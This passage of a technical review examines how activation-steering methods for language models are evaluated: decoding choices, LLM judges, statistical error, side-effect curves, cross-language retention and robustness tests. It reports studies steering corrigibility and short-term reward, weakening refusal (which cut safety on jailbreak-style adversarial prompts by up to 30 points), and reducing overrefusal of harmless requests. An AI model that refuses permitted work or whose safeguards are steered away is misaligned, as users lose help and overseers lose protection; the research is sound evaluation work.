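A larger test, with settings tuned on separate concepts, supports the main result, though the gaps are smaller. Vectors that edited only four prompt tokens scored 0.758 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.859 on Gemma 2 9B and 1.049 on Qwen. Vectors that edited every token, with strengths learned in the same way, scored 0.736, 0.821 and 0.919. The four-token vectors also damaged arithmetic much less. On a short mathematics benchmark, they lowered Qwen's accuracy from 97% to 78%, while the every-token vectors lowered it to 7%.

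The prompts in the ten-concept test averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up a large part of each prompt. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the four-token vectors had lower overall steering scores than the full-sequence vectors on both Gemma models, but not on Qwen.

Bao and colleagues also found that vectors trained for the two positions point in different directions, so applying a vector to tokens it wasn't trained for can put it at a disadvantage. A comparison that fixes one position for every method favours the methods developed for that position.

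### What counts as equal tuning

Researchers can compare methods at one shared layer, at each method's best layer, or with the same number of tuning runs for each method.

Using the same layer for every method takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and gives no method an advantage from a longer search. But it favours methods that work well at that layer. Yang and colleagues use layer 20 for all single-layer methods in SteerScope because HyperSteer, FLAS and S-PSR were developed and tested there. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through Gemma 2 2B but 48% of the way through Gemma 2 9B. On the 2B model, difference-in-means did worse at layer 20 than at layer 10, the other layer AxBench tested. ReFT-r1 scored 2.9 times as much as difference-in-means at layer 20, compared with 2.1 times at layer 10.

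The rule also can't apply to methods that edit several layers, such as LoReFT and A-PSR. If they beat a vector at layer 20, this may be partly because they also edit better layers.

Letting each method use its best layer removes this problem and is closer to what an operator would do. It helps methods that work well at only a few layers, which a shared layer could easily miss. It also favours methods that need little extra compute to try another layer. Difference-in-means can compute vectors for all layers from the same recorded activations, while a trained vector needs a new training run at each one. Teams with limited computing power may therefore search less thoroughly for the trained vector's best layer. COLD-Steer's trained baselines had a similar disadvantage.

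Giving each method the same number of tuning runs keeps any one method from being neglected, but it favours methods with few settings. For difference-in-means, 15 runs cover every combination of three layers and five strengths. A trained method that also has three learning rates and three training lengths has 135 combinations, so 15 runs cover only a ninth of them. Established defaults can make up for this, but they come from earlier tuning that isn't included in the 15 runs.

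The spacing of the tested strengths also affects how useful each run is. Ding and colleagues gave CAA nine strengths, from −2 to 2, and gave PCA 14, from −2 to 24. The strength chosen for CAA was 1, and the nearest alternatives, 0.5 and 1.5, were 50% away. PCA's usual choice was 20, with the nearest alternatives, 18 and 22, 10% away. On Gemma 7B, however, PCA's best strength was 2, and the nearest alternatives were 0, which is no steering, and 4, which doubles the edit. Spacing the strengths by ratio, with a similar range of edit sizes for each method, would have made the searches more equal.

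The cleanest way to test which direction is better is to compare them at the same layer with matched edit sizes, preferably repeating the comparison at a second layer. If the aim is to tell operators which method to use, each method's layer and strength should be chosen separately on held-out data, under the same compute limit for training and test runs combined.

The limit on the number of runs can determine which option scores best. In the open-ended tests by Hundia and colleagues, averaging over answer tokens scored 0.81 after five runs, and using the last prompt token scored 0.80. After the full 110 runs, the last prompt token led by 0.95 to 0.89. Reporting the held-out score at several run limits would show both results.

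## Decoding and scoring the steered text

After choosing a layer and strength, an experimenter must turn the steered model's probabilities into answers and the answers into scores. Either step can change which method scores best, even when the interventions stay the same.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Many steering experiments use greedy decoding because it removes the randomness of sampling. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that any difference between two outputs then comes from α alone. The paper also generates answers at α = 0 and compares them with the model's original answers to check whether the software has changed the text. Small numerical differences between programs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and all the text after that choice may differ.

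But greedy decoding shows only one of the many answers a model might give. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* gives an example in which CAA steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward short-term rewards. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and the model replied that it would prefer "the latter option", so steering seemed to have failed. At the word "latter", however, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had a combined probability of 0.16, so a sampled answer would have favored the car now more often than not. Without steering, the probability of "immediate" was at most about 0.004, roughly a hundredth of its steered value.

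Greedy decoding also tends to get stuck in loops. Once a phrase has appeared twice, a third repetition often becomes the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding can't pick anything else. Strong steering causes loops too, so greedy decoding may exaggerate the damage steering does to the text.

Rare behaviour may not appear at all. If steering raises the chance of a dangerous answer from 1% to 5% on every prompt, greedy decoding would probably show no dangerous answers with or without steering. With sampling, an experimenter would need about 60 answers at the 5% rate for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

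*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tests whether steering toward one behaviour also brings out another, and it uses greedy decoding. The two largest benchmarks mostly use sampling.

| Work | Decoding | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Wu and colleagues | Sampling, temperature 1 | One for each of 10 instructions, per concept and strength |
| SteerScope main tests, Yang and colleagues | Sampling, temperature 1 | One for each of 10 instructions, per concept and strength |
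| SteerScope test of sensitivity to examples | Greedy | One for each of 20 instructions, per concept and draw |
| *Behavioral Couplings* | Greedy | One for each of 10 questions, per condition |

Wu and colleagues chose temperature 1 because they think it resembles ordinary use. They also left out repetition penalties, which many steering papers apply. These penalties make tokens that have already appeared less likely, so they can hide the repetition that strong steering causes. In preliminary experiments, decoding settings changed each method's scores.

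Both benchmarks stop judged answers at 128 tokens. A method whose text falls apart after 200 tokens loses nothing under this limit.

### What several samples per prompt add

Suppose a steered model gives the target answer with probability 0.9 on one type of prompt and 0.3 on another, and the two types are equally common. Its true rate is 60%, which is also what sampling gives on average. If the answer depends on a single token, greedy decoding always produces the target answer on the first type and never on the second, so the measured rate is about 50%.

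The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would approach with unlimited data. In this example, for a random set of 50 prompts, the standard error depends on the decoding as follows.

| Answers collected | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 prompts, greedy | 7.1 points |
| 50 prompts, one sample each | 6.9 points |
| 50 prompts, ten samples each | 4.6 points |
| 500 prompts, one sample each | 2.2 points |

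Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling, but the result still depends on which prompts the experimenter chose. Even unlimited samples on the same 50 prompts would leave a standard error of 4.2 points. For estimating an average rate with a fixed number of generations, adding new prompts is therefore better than drawing more samples per prompt.

Taking several samples per prompt helps show how the behaviour varies across prompts. A rate of 60% could mean that the model is unpredictable on every prompt, or that it almost always shows the behaviour on some prompts and almost never on others. One sample per prompt can't distinguish between these cases.

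### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Many multiple-choice tests use the model's probabilities for the answer letters instead of decoding text. They check which letter has the higher probability, or compute the target letter's share of the letters' total. This scoring takes little compute, needs no judge and detects changes too small to alter the model's written answer.

The share ignores every other token, though. If A has a probability of 0.02 and B has 0.01, A's share is 67%, even though the model would answer with one of the two letters only 3% of the time.

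Scoring the letter the model writes can also mislead, because steering may raise accuracy partly by getting the model to answer at all. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia and colleagues found that unsteered Gemma 2 9B began some answers about short-term rewards with "As", probably the start of "As a language model", while the steered model picked a letter. Accuracy on these questions rose from 24% to 98% with steering, and part of that gain may come from this change.

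Pres and colleagues, in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, set out four criteria for a good test of steering.

- It uses open-ended text, in a context like the one where people will use the model.
- It takes the model's probabilities into account, as well as the text it happens to produce.
- It allows comparisons between different behaviours.
- It compares the steered model with the unsteered one.

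Multiple-choice tests usually fail the first criterion. For example, with CAA steering toward corrigibility, Llama 2 7B Chat authorised a change to its tone when the prompt listed "yes" and "no" as choices. Without the choices, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

To meet all four criteria, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two replies to each open-ended prompt, one showing the target behaviour and one opposing it. They then measured how steering changed each reply's rescaled log-probability. The next table covers the quarter of replies on which the unsteered model least favoured the target behaviour, and a successful intervention has two positive numbers.

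| Intervention | Rise for target replies | Fall for opposing replies |
|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| CAA, subtracting hallucination | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CAA, hallucination | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| CAA, sycophancy | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CAA, short-term reward | −0.02 | 0.05 |

For corrigibility and short-term reward, CAA lowered the probability of both the target replies and the opposing ones. The probability of the opposing replies fell further, so a score based only on the gap between the two would count this as success.

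This method still doesn't test what the steered model writes. Llama might never produce anything like GPT-4's replies, a mismatch that Pres and colleagues acknowledge. Their results also don't show that corrigibility is hard to steer in open-ended text. When Hundia and colleagues built vectors from full written answers instead of letters, the judged corrigibility of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.59 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also used a different model from Pres and colleagues, so the better vectors may not be the only reason for the difference.

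### Does steering follow the meaning or the letter?

Steering can also raise a multiple-choice score by making the model more likely to choose a particular letter. Gao and colleagues tested this with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. They built CAA vectors from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector from taboo to expected was therefore also a vector from A to C.

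They then froze the vectors and reassigned the letters. Suppose A now means "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". If steering changes the model's judgement, A should gain relative to B. If it promotes the original letter, C should gain relative to A.

The table gives gains averaged over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. A gain is a change in the natural logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so a gain of 3 multiplies the ratio by about 20.

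| Meaning of A, B, C | Gain for the original letter | Gain for the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as in construction) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter gained more than the meaning under all five new assignments. The usual test, which keeps the original letters, would not have shown this.

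Gao and colleagues combined the six letter assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), for 108 conditions. The effect of steering depended more on a symbol's place in its set than on its row, so an answer's position on the page didn't explain the result. The effect was weaker for X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 than for the original letters.

Recording the activations at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, reduced the letter effect by 98%. The part of the vector that most directly influenced the choice between letters made up 15% of the vector's squared length but produced 96% of the letter effect.

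The pattern has exceptions. In the test with 108 conditions, Qwen 2.5 7B followed meaning more than letters. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, letters had the larger effect on average, but Qwen was again an exception. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger effect under all five new assignments. The choice of layer might explain the Social Chemistry result. Gao and colleagues steered at middle layers on that dataset, but about three quarters of the way through the network in the main NormBank test. When they steered at the halfway point on NormBank, the letter advantage also disappeared.

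The NormBank vectors were also especially likely to encode answer letters, because each label kept the same letter while the vectors were being built. In the CAA questions that Hundia and colleagues used, the target answer is A as often as B, so the letter component should mostly cancel in the average. Experimenters can balance their own questions this way, then reassign the letters to check that the balancing worked.

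### Combining concept, instruction and fluency

Judged text needs more than one score, since an answer can be full of the target concept and still be useless. AxBench combines its three ratings, each from 0 to 2, with the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. Wu and colleagues publish sample answers to a request to explain natural selection, steered toward positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to their ratings.

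| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting: nature as a sculptor | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SAE: natural selection as a successful event with happy attendees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| ReFT-r1, weak: a playground comparison | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised vector: gibberish with some cheerful words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An arithmetic mean would give the playground answer 1, although it fails to show the concept.

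The order of averaging and combining the ratings affects the final score, as it did in Arad and colleagues' rerun of AxBench. Answers rated (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) each score 0, but averaging the ratings first gives (1, 2, 1) and a score of 1.2. Yang and colleagues avoid this by computing each answer's overall score before averaging, as AxBench does.

The harmonic mean also favors consistent methods. With full marks for instruction and fluency, raising the concept rating from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 points, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. A method that always gets (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5. One that gets (2, 2, 2) half the time and (0, 2, 2) otherwise averages 1.0, even though its average concept rating is the same. Someone who can generate several answers and keep the best might prefer the second method.

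The instruction rating covers only whether the text is on topic, and its prompt tells the judge to ignore how informative the answer is, so a high overall score doesn't mean that an answer is correct.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

AxBench uses a separate prompt for each rating because, with a single combined prompt, the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Wu and colleagues also found that asking the judge for an explanation before the score gave much better results than asking for the score alone.

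Small changes in wording can shift what a rating means. In AxBench, a concept rating of 1 means the answer incorporates the concept minimally or awkwardly. In SteerScope, it means the concept isn't obvious or directly demonstrated. An answer that mentions the concept obviously but awkwardly might get a 1 in AxBench and a 2 in SteerScope, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

The judge's decoding also adds noise. AxBench samples from its judge, GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 1, so the same answer can get different ratings on different runs. SteerScope uses the same judge at temperature 0, which makes ratings more repeatable but not more accurate.

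Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used GPT-4.1 as a judge and averaged the possible scores from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. If the judge gives 60 and 80 a probability of 0.5 each, the weighted average is 70, whereas greedy decoding would report one of the two and discard the judge's uncertainty. But they treated an answer as missing if the judge refused to score it or put too little probability on numbers. If the missing answers are mostly nonsense, leaving them out makes strong steering look better than it is.

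Judges also make mistakes that depend on the kind of text they score. Hundia and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B so strongly toward corrigibility that it kept repeating "What's gonna make it even better?" The judge still gave this output 3 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, but rated its fluency 0, so the paper's fluency filter could catch the problem.

The same paper has another apparent error that a fluency filter wouldn't catch. When offered a smaller reward now or a larger one in a year, the unsteered model said it was an AI and didn't want rewards. The judge gave this answer −5, the score for a focus on the long term, rather than 0, the score for no clear stance. The steered answer chose the smaller reward and got 5, so the measured change was 10 points instead of 5.

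Published examples can be hard to interpret. One AxBench sample, produced by strong ReFT-r1 steering, describes sunshine, laughter and picnics but doesn't mention natural selection, the subject of the instruction. It is rated 0 for the concept and 2 for relevance to the instruction, the reverse of what a reader would expect. The previous sample has the same ratings, so Wu and colleagues may have printed the wrong ones.

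Human ratings can show whether a judge is good enough.

| | AxBench | Test of published CAA vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Five | Two, plus a third to settle disagreements |
| Answers checked | 30 per rater | 180 of 918 |
| Judge | GPT-4o-mini | Median of three LLM judges |
| Correlation between judge and humans | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Correlation between humans | 0.57 | – |

In AxBench, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the ratings are imprecise, since a correlation of 0.58 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. Random errors mostly cancel over thousands of answers, so the judge can still be useful for comparing averages. The higher agreement that Gao and colleagues found may come from combining several judges, from having humans settle the judges' disagreements, or from easier behaviours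 such as refusal.

Correlation also misses some biases. A judge that scored every answer one point above the human rating would correlate perfectly with human ratings. That bias wouldn't affect a ranking of methods, but a bias toward the repetitive text that one method produces would affect it. A human check should therefore include answers from every method and from a range of steering strengths, and report the judge's average error for each.

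### Controls for the direction

A high score after steering doesn't show that the direction of the vector was responsible. Four controls help.

The unsteered model's score shows how much of the behaviour was there before steering. In the multiple-choice tests by Hundia and colleagues, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's corrigibility score from 86% to 100%.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector shows what any change of that size would do. Gao and colleagues averaged the effects of five such vectors and subtracted the result from the steering vector's effect. One weakness of this control is that a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may barely overlap with the directions the model uses.

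A vector built from shuffled labels, like the one Yang and colleagues used, is a stricter control. It comes from real activations and reflects the ways they normally vary, but the two groups of examples no longer differ systematically in the target concept. Random groups have similar averages, so this vector is shorter than the real one and gives a weaker push unless the experimenter rescales it to the same length.

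Reversing a steering vector's sign changes its direction but not its size. On Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that weak steering toward some concepts slightly improved accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gains disappeared or became losses when they reversed the vectors, so a small disturbance alone didn't explain them. If both signs raise a behaviour score, the judge may be responding to damaged text. Reversal is less informative when the behaviour is already rare, because there is little to reduce.

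A vector can pass all four controls and still promote something other than the intended behaviour. When C marks the target answer, a vector that simply favours the letter C would raise the score above the unsteered model's, beat random and shuffled vectors, and have the opposite effect when reversed. Only changing which letter marks the target answer would reveal the problem.

### How large a gap can be chance

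Suppose a steered model gives the target answer to 40 of 50 questions. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057

or 5.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 69% to 91%.

The difference between two methods' scores is more uncertain than either score alone. If both methods score around 80% on separate sets of 50 questions, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 × √2, or about 8 points, so a gap of up to about 16 points could be chance. Reducing that 16-point margin to 5 would take about 500 questions per method.

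When comparing two methods, using the same questions for both usually helps, because hard questions then lower both scores. How much it helps depends on how often their results differ.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 34 | 28 |
| Only A correct | 6 | 12 |
| Only B correct | 0 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance | 3% | 24% |

The last row assumes the methods are equally good, so each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one. The two averages are the same in both cases, but only the first case is reasonable evidence that A is better. Readers can make this calculation if a paper publishes the result for each question.

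Small test sets are common. Hundia and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice questions or 32 open-ended prompts for each behaviour. The median gap between their quickest search and the full sweep was 4 points on the multiple-choice tests, or two questions out of 50. They acknowledge that individual estimates are imprecise and base their conclusions on 15 combinations of model and behaviour.

The formula fails when a behaviour never appears, because it gives a standard error of zero. In *Behavioral Couplings*, steering toward one behaviour never produced another in a version of Qwen 3.5 9B without the paper's fine-tuning. With ten questions per condition, 0% is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The result was the same at every layer and strength tested, which makes a rate that high less likely. But the paper used greedy decoding, which could have missed a behaviour that had a low probability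 on every question.

A different problem in large benchmarks is that answers about the same concept aren't independent. SteerScope has 5,000 answers, from 500 concepts with ten prompts each, but all ten answers for a concept depend on the same intervention. Suppose steering scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 between concepts and 0.6 within a concept. Treating all 5,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.011, but the correct value is 0.024.

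Yang and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole concepts. They draw a new set of concepts from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recompute the score, repeating this process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of these scores form the confidence interval. This interval reflects variation from the choice of concepts, but not from retraining the interventions, sampling new answers or rerunning the judge.

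## Measuring side effects and robustness

A steering method can score well on its target behaviour while making the model worse at arithmetic or more likely to answer harmful requests. These side effects usually grow with steering strength. Testing two methods at a single strength therefore can't show which one does less damage for the same amount of the target behaviour.

### Trade-off curves

The next table shows two invented methods at four strengths. The effect is the gain in a concept score that ranges from 0 to 2. The side effect is the average loss on other tests, as a fraction of each test's scale.

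| Strength | Effect of A | Cost of A | Effect of B | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 0.14 |

Method B is the better choice when the strength can be adjusted, because it has smaller side effects than A for the same steering effect. At an effect of 1.0, the side effects are 0.08 with B and 0.12 with A. At an effect of 1.2, they are 0.14 and 0.20. An experimenter who tested both methods only at strength 2 would report that A is better, because its effect at that strength is 1.0 and B's is 0.6.

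Plotting side effects against the intended effect at every strength gives each method a curve, and B's curve lies below A's throughout. One setting dominates another if it has a larger intended effect and smaller side effects. When two curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much of the intended effect the operator needs. A method with no adjustable strength, such as a fixed prompt, appears as a single point.

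### Eleven side effects in one number

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues drew these curves on Gemma 2 2B and 9B for 23 methods: 19 steering methods, two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. They ended each curve where the target concept was most prominent, because increasing the strength further only adds damage.

The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the target concept appears, one measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how a method depends on its training data. The other eleven measure side effects.

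| Area | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Capabilities | Relevance to the instruction; IFEval (instructions that a program can check); SuperGLUE (language understanding); MMLU (knowledge); MATH (mathematics) |
| Safety and reliability | Harmful requests answered; harmless requests refused; social bias when the context is ambiguous; social bias when it is clear; TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |

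The composite side effect is the average loss, after dividing each loss by the metric's range:

composite = (1/11) × Σ (loss on metric j / range of metric j)

For example, a fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 2 is a loss of 0.1. A fall in MMLU accuracy from 70% to 65% is a loss of 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.15/11, or about 0.014.

Improvements count as negative losses in the composite, so they can cancel out harms. If steering makes a model answer harmful requests 20 percentage points more often and refuse harmless ones 20 points less often, the composite stays at zero even though the model has become less safe.

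Measured this way, no steering method dominated Yang and colleagues' main prompting baseline on either model. At the strength with the best overall score, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, respectively. A composite of 0.12 equals a loss of 12% of the scale on each of the eleven metrics. Learned interventions generally had better curves than methods that need no training.

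The prompt didn't dominate every other method either, because A-PSR expressed the target concept more strongly. An operator who needs that extra strength may accept the damage. Yang and colleagues also see these stronger settings as a reason to keep using steering.

### Changing the weights and the models

Giving each metric equal weight is a judgement about what matters. It makes safety and reliability five elevenths of the composite score and fluency one eleventh. A company building a mathematics tutor would probably choose different weights.

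To test this, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and recomputed every composite. For each set, they checked whether any other method dominated the prompt. They repeated this for three ways of drawing the weights.

| Weights | Prompt undominated, 2B | Prompt undominated, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every combination equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
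| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result therefore doesn't depend on exactly equal weights. The last row matters most to an operator who cares about only one or two abilities. In that row, another method dominated the prompt in about one in nine draws on the 2B model and one in thirteen on the 9B model. The test also treats the measured losses as exact, but five of the eleven metrics cover only 50 concepts, so some close comparisons might come out differently with other concepts.

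Individual metrics ranked the methods differently. The rankings agreed more on the 9B model than on the 2B model, except that refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most other metrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that the 2B model fails many of the harder questions without steering, which leaves less ability for steering to damage. Their mathematics test uses only the dataset's easiest level, probably for a similar reason.

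It is harder to tell whether the finding applies to current models. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In a separate test on English instructions, both leading methods reduced the relevance of responses less on the larger model. On a scale from 0 to 2, the loss from prompting fell from 0.11 on the 2B model to 0.04 on the 9B model, and the loss from A-PSR fell from 0.48 to 0.20. A-PSR's loss of fluency rose slightly, from 0.07 to 0.10. Larger models might follow prompts better, tolerate steering better, or both.

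### When steering moves related behaviours

An average over general benchmarks can miss changes in behaviours closely related to the one being steered. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes across nine aspects of safety and 18 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to refuse less, to make fewer false claims of two kinds, or to show less explicit or implicit bias. After each intervention, they also measured all the other aspects.

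They measure effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

Raising a score from 0.8 to 0.9 achieves half of the possible improvement, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 achieves an eighth. The entanglement metric measures side effects as the root mean square of the score changes on the other datasets. Changes of +0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0 give an entanglement of 0.14, whereas their plain average is zero. Squaring prevents the cancelling that occurs in SteerScope's composite, but it counts a gain as a side effect just as much as an equal loss.

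Social behaviours changed the most, with losses of up to 76%. These include flattering users, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Weakening refusal often lowered scores on everyday moral judgements, by up to 26%. Steering against false claims shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another. Reasoning ability changed little, so testing only on reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of these effects.

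Two methods aimed at the same behaviour can have different side effects. Siu and colleagues used PCA and CAA to steer Llama 3.1 8B away from claims that neither the prompt nor the training data supported. PCA also reduced answers that contradicted the prompt, while CAA made them more common.

The rule for choosing the layer and strength affected entanglement too. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit. Without this filter, steering was at least as effective against refusal and false claims, but entanglement often more than doubled. Replacing the filter with a CAST-style check on each input gave better trade-offs for these two targets. The check worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions looked like the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold.

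Their most consistently effective method removes a difference-in-means direction from the activations at every layer, whereas their version of CAA adds a vector at one layer. The first method's lead may therefore come from how it edits the activations, or at how many layers, rather than from a better direction.

### Specificity with the same control objective

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity, the absence of unintended changes, into three kinds. General specificity means that steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that steering preserves a closely related behaviour, and robust specificity means that it still does so when the inputs change.

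Their main example is overrefusal, when a model rejects a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They aim to make the model answer such requests while still refusing harmful ones.

One of the five methods they tested, partial orthogonalisation, has this second requirement built in. It computes one direction for mistaken refusals and another for justified refusals, then removes the part of the first that overlaps with the second. The other four normally receive no information about justified refusals, so an ordinary comparison would have favoured partial orthogonalisation.

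Goyal and Daumé therefore adapted the other methods. The original positive examples were harmless requests with helpful answers, and the negative examples were harmless requests with refusals. They added harmful requests with refusals to the positive examples. Since refusals now appeared on both sides, a method could no longer succeed just by learning to avoid them. They also chose each method's strength by the steered model's compliance with harmless requests minus its compliance with harmful ones.

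The table shows the results on Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points. The last column covers harmful requests in prompts written to get around the model's safeguards.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | Same, harder set from another source | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 43% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference-in-means | +8 | +15 | −4 | −28 |
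| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised vector | +4 | −21 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −3 | −25 |

Every method became much less safe on adversarial prompts, although most would appear safe in a test with ordinary harmful requests. On the other three models, safety on adversarial prompts fell by 5 to 18 points. Partial orthogonalisation lost 3 to 6 points less than difference-in-means on all four models. Its built-in control gave it a modest advantage once its rivals had the same objective.

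The activations suggest an explanation. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful requests in adversarial prompts had activations much closer to those of harmless requests than ordinary harmful requests did. Steering that makes the model more helpful with harmless-looking inputs may therefore affect adversarial prompts too. Adding known adversarial prompts to the tuning data might help, but Goyal and Daumé point out that this may not protect against new ones.

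Steering models to trust the supplied text over their own knowledge produced a similar pattern. The steered models followed updated information more often and could still answer from memory when they had no text, but irrelevant or misleading text also influenced them more.

Their conclusion that general abilities largely survived deserves some caution. Difference-in-means lowered MMLU accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B by 7 points, which they treat as statistically insignificant. The lack of significance doesn't show that accuracy was unaffected, and a real drop of that size would matter to an operator.

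### Steering in other languages

Inputs can also change without adversarial intent, for example when a user writes in another language. Yang and colleagues tested each intervention, which had been built and tuned in English, with the same 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in overall score in the four other languages, divided by the gain in English. Each gain is measured against the unsteered model in the same language, so any weakness the original model has in Korean doesn't count against steering.

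| Method | 2B, English | 2B, other languages | 2B, retention | 9B, English | 9B, other languages | 9B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.844 | 0.846 | 100% | 1.028 | 0.978 | 95% |
| Simple prompting | 0.601 | 0.591 | 98% | 0.985 | 0.848 | 86% |
| A-PSR | 0.947 | 0.867 | 92% | 1.180 | 1.134 | 96% |
| S-PSR | 0.321 | 0.261 | 82% | 0.935 | 0.870 | 93% |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 0.735 | 92% | 0.690 | 0.650 | 94% |
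| LoReFT | 0.877 | 0.694 | 79% | 0.917 | 0.730 | 80% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 66% | 0.576 | 0.351 | 61% |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 0.335 | 57% | 0.913 | 0.698 | 76% |
| RePS | 0.633 | 0.363 | 57% | 0.879 | 0.672 | 76% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.219 | 0.101 | 46% | 0.346 | 0.305 | 88% |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 0.262 | 43% | 0.854 | 0.597 | 70% |
| Linear probe | 0.086 | 0.032 | – | 0.212 | 0.260 | 123% |

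(Simple prompting uses one fixed instruction, with only the concept changed. Yang and colleagues don't compute retention when the English gain is below 0.1.)

Retention can give a misleading ranking because it ignores the size of the gain. The linear probe had the highest retention on the 9B model, yet its gain in the other languages was less than a quarter of A-PSR's. A-PSR had a higher overall score than prompting in the other languages on both models, although this score leaves out most of the side effects that the composite includes.

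Most methods still produced the target concept in the other languages but damaged the answers more. On the 2B model, HyperSteer's concept gain was almost the same in English (0.79) and the other languages (0.80), but its relevance loss rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its fluency loss from 0.16 to 0.45. FLAS was an exception, as its concept gain fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Methods like HyperSteer might have worked better outside English with a weaker setting.

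### Pass or fail at a fixed setting

At the one strength that FaithSteer-BENCH fixes for each method, the method has to pass three tests, which Ding and colleagues call gates.

- For controllability, the target answer must reach an average probability of at least 0.70 and gain at least 0.15 over the unsteered model. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and the variance of the gain across questions must not exceed 0.02.
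- For utility, accuracy on general benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- For robustness, the target probability must keep at least 80% of its normal value under every kind of changed input.

The changed inputs include an added role description, different answer symbols, and questions encoded as strings of letters and digits. Ding and colleagues report full verdicts for steering toward refusal with two methods, CAA and a probe-based method they call ITI. The next table gives the average probability of the target answer and the lowest share retained under any change. The encoded questions produced the lowest share in every row.

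| Model | Method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, encoded questions | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
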